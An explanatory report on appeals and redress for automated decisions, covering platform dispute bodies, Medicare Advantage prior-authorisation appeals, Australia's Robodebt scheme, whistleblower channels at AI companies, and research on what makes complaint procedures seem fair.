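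Even a decision on the merits does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the process in good faith. Three campaign groups won 68% of more than 1,000 reviewed disputes about hate speech that platforms had left up, but the centre knows of platforms carrying out only a handful of those decisions. In another case, it found that a video of a newsreader, altered with AI to mislead people about the war in Ukraine, broke TikTok's rules, but TikTok still had the video up in mid-April. Platforms don't consistently report what they do after a decision, so nobody can calculate an overall compliance rate.

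The 59% figure doesn't show that platforms get most moderation decisions wrong, because people and campaign groups choose which cases to bring and presumably choose ones they expect to win. Platforms also pay these bodies' fees whatever the outcome, so a body that often rules in users' favour may attract more business. The 35% rate for suspensions suggests that the centre doesn't side with users automatically, though that rate is based on few cases. Many users never hear of this option, and in its first report Appeals Centre Europe accused platforms of keeping dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept secret".

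### Appealing a refused insurance claim

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. More than half of the people on Medicare now use Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. These insurers often require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Insurers increasingly use AI to review these requests, but the national figures don't show which refusals involved AI.

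Suppose a woman who has broken her hip needs a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and her insurer refuses to cover it. The insurer must send her written reasons, but it usually doesn't say in them whether software recommended the refusal. She or her doctor can ask the insurer to reconsider and can submit more medical evidence. In an urgent case, the insurer must answer within 72 hours. If it upholds the refusal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. After that, she can appeal to an administrative judge, if enough money is at stake, and eventually to a federal court.

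On paper, the Medicare Advantage appeals procedure is much stronger than the one Article 21 offers social media users, but few patients use it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, gives the latest detailed national figures. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

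The share of appealed refusals that insurers reverse varies greatly with the insurer and the treatment. Kaiser reversed 51% and Centene 95.5%. For nursing facilities, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that patients appealed 18% of refusals and insurers reversed 95% of those. The report covers 19 insurers' requests from June 2024. naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals. For long-term hospitals, a companion report put the reversal rate at 36%, according to ASHE, an association for people who run health facilities.

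KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. This is lower than earlier figures, but it doesn't show a decline, because the analysis covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and weights the insurers by enrolment. It is more useful for comparing types of insurance. The rate was 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Unlike Medicare Advantage plans, neither sends upheld refusals to an outside reviewer automatically. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may look harder at a Medicare Advantage appeal because they know an independent reviewer will see the case if they refuse again. If that is right, automatic outside review also helps patients whose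 cases never reach the reviewer. But the three types of plan differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't establish that outside review causes the higher reversal rate.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Plaintiffs in a 2023 class action against UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict, an algorithm naviHealth used to estimate how much care patients would need, has an error rate of 90%. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs took the 90% figure from the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, but they also say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The figure therefore leaves out nearly everyone who was refused, so it can't be an error rate for all refusals.

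Of 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals nationally, patients and doctors appealed about 471,500 and won about 380,500. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal deserved to fail, the total number of mistakes would still depend on how many of the 3.63 million unappealed refusals were wrong.

| Assumed share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals in total | Share of all refusals |
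|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 million | 9% |
| 10% | 0.74 million | 18% |
| 40% | 1.83 million | 45% |
| 80.7% | 3.31 million | 81% |

The same reversal rate is compatible with an error rate of 9% or 81%, or 98% if every unappealed refusal was wrong. Doctors may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, so the unappealed refusals would be wrong less often than the appealed ones. But some of the sickest patients may be too ill to appeal, and the refusals they received could be wrong just as often.

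A reversal on appeal does not always mean the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer was right to refuse based on the information it had, though it may have asked for the document badly. Finding the true error rate would require independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

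A reversal rate of 95% is still a good reason to investigate. An insurer that loses nearly every appeal about nursing care is either making bad decisions or collecting poor information, and in both cases patients wait longer for care.

### Do explanations and appeals make decisions seem fairer?

People may also decide not to appeal because they expect it to be pointless. Designers hope to change that expectation with explanations, human reviewers and a clear way to object. A few experiments have tested whether such features make a decision seem fairer.

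Studies of appeals have conflicting results. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment on social media moderation that compared several kinds of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals improved how fair, accountable or trustworthy people found the decision, or how much control they felt they had. In their written appeals, participants often objected to the use of automation or to inconsistent rules as well as to the decision itself.

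In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that a chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. They asked 267 people to judge a loan decision in an invented scenario, varying whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a chance to contest it. Explanations made people more satisfied with the information they had received. Human oversight had no detectable effect, although a study of this size could have missed a small one.

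The setting may account for the difference. Yurrita and colleagues' participants judged an imaginary lender, while Vaccaro and colleagues asked about a kind of company that people already had opinions about. An appeal button may do little for a company that people think will ignore them, though neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

The null result for human oversight is surprising because people say they want human reviewers. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between review procedures and found that they preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. Perhaps people care less about having a human supervise the original decision than about having one hear their objection afterwards.

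Perceived fairness may also depend on who the human is. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people and then ran an experiment with 223, varying the human decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the human's profile affected how capable, well-meaning and honest the decision-makers seemed, and perceived capability and honesty in turn influenced perceived fairness. An organisation that promises "human review" should therefore say what the reviewer knows and is allowed to do. All these studies measure what people think of a procedure, so a company could score well on them even if it rejected every appeal.

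### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same error hundreds of thousands of times, even though people could request reviews and appeal to a tribunal. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to reclaim money from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme's simple software, which used no AI, compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total, so the software spread that total evenly across the year.

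Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The software spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, it calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, even though she owes nothing.

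The law required the government to establish that a debt existed, but in practice the student had to disprove it by finding payslips or bank statements that could be several years old. If she couldn't find them, or a letter went to an old address, Centrelink relied on her averaged income. Centrelink had previously done more of this checking itself by asking employers for records. Robodebt let it raise far more debts by passing this work to people who were much less able to do it.

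People could ask Centrelink for a review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where some of them won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, decided that an average could not by itself prove a debt. That reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging. But decisions at this level were not published and did not bind the government in other cases. The government accepted its losses and kept sending the letters rather than appealing to a higher level, which might have led to a public ruling.

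Legal aid lawyers then turned to the Federal Court. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the government cancelled her debt and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, sued a few months later. This time the government conceded, and in November 2019 the court declared her debt invalid. Days earlier, 32 months after Carney's decision, the government had stopped relying on averages alone.

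Most people got their remedy without appealing. In 2020 the government announced refunds, and in June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. According to the judgment, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Split equally among those who had paid, the compensation would have come to less than A$300 each. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that averaging was probably unlawful unless the law was changed. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

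Some of the harm could not be repaired. People had borrowed money to pay debts they did not owe, and relatives told the commission that family members had killed themselves after receiving the letters.

### Should appeals be complaints about the system?

Robodebt supports a wider criticism of individual appeals. *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, an essay in the online magazine Psyche, argues that appeals can make an unfair system more unequal. People with money, time and education are more likely to appeal, so errors in their cases get corrected while other people's remain. The essay proposes instead treating an appeal as a complaint that the whole system works badly, to be handled by a mandatory audit or an ombudsman.

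Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 1,000 people who can get help from a lawyer or a well-informed relative, and 1,000 who can't. If 30% of the first group and 5% of the second appeal, and 80% of appeals in each group succeed, appeals correct 240 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Both groups started with the same number of wrongful refusals, but after appeals, 760 people in the first group and 960 in the second still lack the benefit they are entitled to.

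Appeals have increased inequality, but they have also got 280 people their money and left nobody worse off. Abolishing appeals would restore equality by taking that money away from them. The criticism is much stronger when people compete for a fixed number of places. The essay's main example is the grades that exam boards estimated by algorithm in 2020. If wealthier families successfully contest their children's grades, those children may take university places from others whose grades were also too low.

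The essay also warns that human review can add mistakes. It cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which simple statistical formulas often predicted better than experts. But an appeal is a different task from prediction, because a reviewer with the student's payslips has information that the Robodebt software lacked. The essay also gives figures for MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect benefit fraud. About 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS made by itself between 2013 and 2015 were false, compared with about 44% when staff worked with it. These figures give human review some support, although the staff may have had easier cases and 44% is still terrible.

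An audit may show that a system works well on average but do nothing for the people whose cases it decided wrongly. Auditors can also miss the main problem. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and recommended improvements, but did not establish that the debts were unlawful, and the scheme ran for more than two years afterwards.

It is better to keep individual appeals and use each successful one to help other people too. When a reviewer finds an error that could affect others, the organisation should have to check all its decisions for the same error and correct it without waiting for more appeals. In the benefits example, if one fault caused all the wrong refusals, a single successful appeal from either group would help all 2,000 people. Under this rule, the Australian government would have had to recheck every averaged debt in 2017.

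Such a duty would make every appeal more consequential for organisations, so they might fight harder or quietly settle the riskiest cases, as the Australian government tried to do with Masterton. The duty should therefore apply when an organisation concedes as well as when it loses, and an outside body should be able to see the cases it settles.

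## Whistleblower channels for AI company staff

Before Robodebt began, government lawyers warned that it was probably unlawful, but the people who later received its letters had no way of knowing that. People harmed by AI systems are often in the same position, because test results and internal warnings stay inside the company. An employee may therefore be the only person who can connect a harm to its cause. Staff can also spot a danger before there is a victim to complain.

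A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might stop it. Whistleblower laws usually forbid employers to punish people for reporting illegal acts, but many AI risks don't involve breaking a law. Suppose an engineer in California finds that a planned update makes a chatbot more likely to encourage users' delusions, and her managers decide to release it anyway. The state's general whistleblower law protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking a law, but she may struggle to name one that the release would break.

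New York protects some whistleblowers whom California's SB 53 does not. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, New York also protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. California's law also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

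### Why companies want to hear first

Companies have good reasons to want such concerns raised internally and kept confidential. An engineer who gives a newspaper the details of a model's safeguards may help criminals get round them. OpenAI distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets when it announced its *Raising Concerns Policy*. Internal reporting can also be much faster. A manager could tell the engineer the same day that another team has already fixed the problem she found, or stop the release if she is right, while a regulator might need weeks to understand the question. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* adds that executives fear their companies will become unmanageable, since staff at AI companies disagree about safety almost daily.

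These are strong arguments for having an internal channel and for limiting what staff give to the press, but they are weaker against going to a regulator, which can keep a trade secret. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic later supported California's SB 53, which includes whistleblower protections.

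Internal reporting is also riskier for the employee. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). About 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of the people in the retaliation cases it documented. If both figures described the same 100 whistleblowers, and 20 of them suffered retaliation, those 20 would include 19 of the 75 who first reported internally (25%) and one of the other 25 (4%). The figures describe different groups, so this sixfold difference is only a rough guide. But some difference is likely, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

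### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, or lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a promise not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

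The following month, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such reports. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask how the company protected whistleblowers. In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

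### Reporting inside the company

If the engineer worked at OpenAI, the company would expect her to raise the problem in ordinary discussions first, under the current version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). If that failed, or she felt uncomfortable doing it, she could go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line. The line accepts anonymous reports and lets the company send her questions without learning who she is.

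Compliance would then consult experts and check whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. It could refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. It could also end the review if it concluded that the right people had already decided. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. The engineer could therefore learn only that her managers were entitled to make the decision she objected to.

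OpenAI's policy offers a fuller process to someone who reports misconduct, such as a colleague intentionally breaking a safety policy, than to someone who raises a safety concern. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, gathers evidence and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises to tell the person when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadlines. The policy states no right of appeal in either case.

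SB 53 should fill part of this gap. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to let certain staff anonymously report catastrophic risks or breaches of the Act. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share the reports and its responses with its directors every quarter. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy commits to neither. OpenAI may do both in practice, but an employee who read only the policy would not know to expect monthly updates.

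Anonymous reporting also protects staff less than it appears to. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously. In the main text of the 2026 version, OpenAI instead assures staff that it can't access the technical data that would identify them. This doesn't help much if a report describes test results that only three people had seen. A rule against trying to identify whistleblowers would protect them better, and OpenAI could easily restore it.

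A company's written ban on retaliation may not be enforceable. AIWI warns that most American technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at any time, and that an internal policy usually gives them no legal rights beyond those in law. It advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, because the company's lawyers must act in its interest.

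### Reporting to a regulator

#### California

Under SB 53 and the state's general law, any employee can report a breach of the Act to a government agency, such as the company hiding a critical safety incident or failing to follow its own published safety framework. This is an improvement, because breaking such a framework was not in itself illegal before SB 53.

SB 53 also protects employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken, but only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks a court could read this as covering a handful of safety specialists or much of the company. Covered employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues with the power to act.

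The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident. The engineer's concern would probably fail this test, even if she worked on the safety team, because each user's delusion would be a separate incident. The Act also covers only a few kinds of danger, such as a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction or escapes human control. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk is large enough.

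If an employee reports a concern to the Attorney General's hotline, the hotline refers her to whichever authority seems appropriate. It's unclear what happens next, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. If the company dismisses her for a protected report, the state can fine it up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of $500 million. A lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

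#### The European Union

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for insiders to anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law against retaliation, to people who report such breaches. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), a law firm's review, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of that protection. Before then, the Directive covered reports about AI only if they also concerned another area of EU law, such as product safety or data protection.

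The Directive generally requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. National authorities have the same deadlines but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. The Directive does not impose these deadlines on the AI Office, which is an EU body. Under the Directive, workers can go straight to an authority, and protection covers contractors, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower as well as employees.

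An engineer in Dublin would have a better case than her colleague in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to public health. A chatbot that encouraged delusions on a large scale might well be covered. Staff at a company that makes hiring software have less to report for now, since the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The engineer in California could probably use the AI Office's reporting tool too, but European employment law is unlikely to protect her from being fired.

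#### Washington

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would help her more. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay. Twenty-two organisations have backed the bill, according to Senator Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed it still in committee in June 2026.

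Neither this bill nor SB 53 pays whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concludes that programmes work better if they offer financial rewards, protection and anonymity. Thirty cases can't show how much each feature adds, and all of them predate today's chatbots. But a reward makes sense for people who may lose a very well-paid job and valuable equity.

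The SEC already runs a reward programme for whistleblowers. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, explains that the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The engineer could use this route only if the company had broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about the chatbot's safety. She would also have to tell the SEC itself. The Supreme Court has ruled that people who report only to their employer don't qualify for protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the reward programme.

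### Going public

SB 53 does not protect the engineer if she goes to a journalist. OpenAI lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct, so she could lose her job for an article that was accurate and changed the company's mind. Her colleague in Dublin might be safe. As the European appendix to OpenAI's policy explains, EU law can protect someone who goes public in any of these situations:

- she has already reported the problem, and nobody took appropriate action in time
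- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public
- she reasonably believes that an official report would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

Public warnings can lead companies to make changes. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, warned that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft updated some of the product's safety features but never withdrew it. AIWI reviewed his case and those of five other named technology whistleblowers. All six had tried internal channels first, and in every case the company changed something afterwards. However, cases like these become known because somebody escalated them, so they can't show how often a company quietly fixes a problem after an internal report, or how often an employee gives up.

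The risk continues after someone leaves the company. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and later published a critical memoir. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta's AI staff have reason to take note of her case, even though it isn't about AI safety.

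### Which policies are public

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and, as a second step, figures on how well their channels work. At the time, only one of six companies, OpenAI, had published its policy, and none had published outcomes. *Call on AI Companies*, which announced the campaign, argued that such policies contain no trade secrets and that employees can't otherwise compare the protection companies offer. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

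In December 2025 Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. Other misconduct is covered by documents that are still private. In January 2026 OpenAI expanded its policy from three pages to 13. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made, though OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving them.

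The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that by June 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had still not published full whistleblowing policies. Google and Meta describe their channels in codes of conduct and gave the institute further details in a survey.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct and harassment policy |
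| Who is covered | Employees, contractors and others who work for it | Employees, directors and apparently research partners | Employees and extended workforce | A broad group, by its own account |
| Who handles reports | Compliance, HR, legal or security staff | The officer in charge of the framework, or the president if the report is about that officer | Not clear from public documents | For AI risks, a planned process that sends reports to executives, including the Chief AI Officer |
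| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages | Unclear | Yes, in the planned process |
| Feedback | Update within 30 days for misconduct, no deadline for safety concerns | No deadline | Little detail | No deadline |
| Appeal | None stated | None stated | Some provision, by its own account | None stated |
| Retaliation | Banned, and confidentiality agreements can't block reports to authorities | Banned, with an exception to confidentiality agreements for safety reports | Banned, with a similar exception by its own account | Banned, with no such exception found |
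| Published outcomes | None | None | None | None |

The biggest weakness is who handles the reports. At Anthropic, someone who thinks the company has broken its safety framework reports to the officer responsible for that framework. Meta plans to send reports about AI risks to the executive in charge of AI. These people understand the technical questions and can act quickly, but they may have approved the decision the employee is complaining about. Letting employees appeal to independent board members would reduce this problem while keeping the experts involved.

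The institute scored the quality of the four companies' policies between 4.7 and 5.7 out of 10. None of the other five companies it examined scored more than 1, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. Small differences between the top four mean little. The institute gave OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Google's 5.6 depends heavily on survey answers that outsiders can't check against a published policy. The institute also signed AIWI's campaign, so it is not a neutral judge of how much publishing a policy matters.

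The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models may put some pressure on companies to publish their whistleblower policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Under the code, a company with a healthy risk culture might remind workers of its whistleblower policy every year and make it easy to find, for example on its website. Publication is only an example, so Google and xAI could keep their policies private without breaking the code.

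All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their channels work. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy but has not committed to publishing regular figures. Some companies in other industries do publish figures. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Without such figures, an employee at an AI company can't find out whether anyone has used the channel or whether those who did still work there.

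### Whether staff know and trust their channels

The evidence about what staff think is thin, and most of it comes from AIWI. Its campaign page describes interviews with an unstated number of current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. "A large share" did not know about their company's internal system or did not understand it. One insider wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and another expected that using the official channel would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in whistleblowing training, which would be a good reason to avoid the training.

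The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, which accompanies an interview with AIWI's founder, reports that most of the insiders surveyed did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was serious. The survey predates Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's longer one, so awareness may have improved. People who answer questions from a whistleblowing charity may also be unusually worried about their employer or interested in whistleblowing.

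The second finding suggests that staff need advice as well as a reporting form. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask whether her test results were alarming before she decided whether to report anyone. A company could offer a similar service, but she might worry that it would remember she had asked.

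Workplace culture may keep AI engineers from acting on ethical risks they recognise. Doctoral research described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* found this effect, and the researchers plan to test it with a larger survey.

Companies could also survey their own staff. The Future of Life Institute's idea of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of employees agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Even with a high score, companies could miss failures unless they also asked the people who had used the channel.

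AIWI is now running a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part, and every question is optional, including the one about where they work. The questions cover what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they know. AIWI has promised a report but hasn't posted results or a sample size on the survey's page. Because participation is voluntary, the results won't show what share of all AI staff distrust their channels.

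Anonymity makes it hard to confirm that respondents work at these companies. AIWI relies on how it recruits people, questions that only an insider could easily answer, and checks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. It promises "no metadata collection" near the top of the page, then explains further down that it monitors metadata to catch impostors. An employee already nervous about being identified could reasonably decide not to continue after reading that.

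## Which features of a channel predict trust

Surveys of AI company staff can show whether people trust a channel, but not which change would make them trust it more. For decades, researchers in other fields have studied complaint procedures in shops, courts, ombudsman schemes and large companies. They seldom measured trust. Most asked whether people found the procedure fair, were satisfied with it or accepted the decision, and a few counted how many people used it. None of these is quite the same as trust. A customer can be satisfied with a refund from a company she no longer trusts, and employees whose employer had betrayed them did not report trusting its managers any less.

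The evidence also varies in strength. A randomized experiment can show that a feature changes what people think. An audit, in which a researcher contacts the channel, shows whether it works but not how users feel about it. Company records can link the use of a channel to later events, but the link may not be causal, since a well-run company may have both a busy hotline and few lawsuits. Surveys are the weakest guide to causes, because people who win their cases tend to praise everything about the process.

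### What makes a procedure seem fair

Procedural justice is how fair people think the process behind a decision was, as distinct from the decision itself. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who studied how people judge the police and courts, identified four components: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. Suppose a platform suspends a photographer's account. She has voice if she can give her side. The reviewer is neutral if he applies the same rule to her as to everyone else, and respectful if he is polite and takes her problem seriously. His motives seem trustworthy if she believes he wants to get the answer right and isn't just protecting the company. That belief is already a kind of trust, so it's unsurprising that surveys find it goes with trust in the institution.

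Voice is the feature that experiments have tested most. The photographer might value it because she hopes to change the decision, or because she takes being heard as a sign that the platform thinks she matters. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, separated these two reasons. They gave students a scheduling task and set a target for how much work to do. Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed the target, some could comment only after hearing that it was final, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke, even though they could no longer change the target.

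*Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice (2003)* also supports the idea that people value being heard for its own sake. Participants appraised their own written work after researchers promised them different amounts of influence over the evaluation. The more they appreciated the chance to speak, the more just they found the process.

Some research suggests that adding a comment box nobody reads can backfire. Folger and colleagues (1979) gave people an unfair outcome after letting some of them have a say. When participants learned that a peer also thought the outcome unfair, those who had been given a say were less satisfied than those who had not, which psychologists call the frustration effect. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, de Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) studied employees whose managers asked for opinions they had no intention of considering. Employees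 who noticed this spoke up less and had more conflict with one another. The study was a survey, so it can't prove that the insincere requests caused these problems.

The experiments lasted minutes and the stakes were small. A student given a slightly unwelcome target has little reason to resent a polite experimenter, and will probably never learn what other students thought. People with complaints about a large platform can compare notes online within hours. If hundreds of them find that they all wrote careful appeals and got the same stock reply, their situation is much more like the one in which Folger and colleagues saw voice backfire. A company that asks for comments should therefore say in advance whether those comments can change the decision. If they can't, it could still ask for them as advice on future cases.

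### What customers respond to

Companies lose money when customers leave, so marketing researchers have tested responses to complaints far more often than anyone has tested redress for AI harms. *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses* (Gelbrich and Roschk, 2011) combined 87 studies covering 28,826 people. The table gives the average correlations. The top three rows cover how fair customers thought the response was, and the bottom three cover what the company did.

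| | Satisfaction with how the company handled the complaint | Overall satisfaction with the company | Intention to remain a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome seemed fair | .67 | .68 | .52 |
| Treatment by staff seemed fair | .51 | .72 | .56 |
| Procedure seemed fair | .50 | .63 | .55 |
| Company gave compensation or an apology | .35 | .37 | .20 |
| Staff were attentive and explained the problem | .24 | .34 | .26 |
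| Complaining was easy and the response prompt | .23 | .30 | .22 |

A correlation of .67 means that the perceived fairness of the outcome accounts for about 45% of the differences in satisfaction with handling. A company couldn't expect that large an effect from paying people more, because the same customers judged both fairness and satisfaction, and a pleased customer tends to rate everything highly. The bottom rows are more useful to a designer because researchers controlled what the company did in most of those studies. In these rows, compensation accounts for about 12% of the differences and an easy, prompt procedure for about 5%. These figures depend on how generous the refunds and how long the delays were in each experiment, so the relative importance of money and speed could differ in other settings.

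The outcome matters most to how people judge the handling of a complaint. When Gelbrich and Roschk analysed the fairness of outcome, treatment and procedure together, only outcome fairness clearly predicted satisfaction with handling. The three ratings correlate at about .6, which makes their effects hard to separate. Orsingher, Valentini and de Angelis (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Satisfaction with Complaint Handling in Services*, found the same order across 60 studies, with outcome first, treatment next and procedure having only a weak effect. The two analyses draw on much of the same literature, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

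Treatment predicts overall satisfaction with the company at least as well as the outcome does. The difference between .72 and .68 is too small to rank them, but the pattern differs from the first column. In *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), Lind and Tyler similarly concluded from research on courts and politics that people's satisfaction with a result depends mainly on the result, while their opinion of the institution depends more on how it treated them. Trust in a channel seems closer to an opinion of the institution than to satisfaction with a result.

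Gelbrich and Roschk left trust out of their analysis because few studies had measured it, and those that did disagreed about its role. Tax, Brown and Chandrashekaran (1998) did measure trust, and found that customers who were more satisfied with how a company had handled their complaint also trusted the company more. This result comes from a survey, so loyal customers may simply have been easier to please.

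These findings apply best to someone who pays for a chatbot and complains about it. The last column doesn't apply to a woman whose face appears in a deepfake on a site she has never used. But Gelbrich and Roschk also advise companies to focus particularly on fair treatment when the failure didn't cost the customer money. Many AI harms, including Allan Brooks's delusion, are nonfinancial.

### When the complainant loses

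Any honest channel has to turn some people down. In a review of 45 samples, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) found that a fair procedure makes the most difference to people who get a bad outcome. Someone who loses has more reason than someone who wins to ask how the reviewer decided and whether she had a fair chance.

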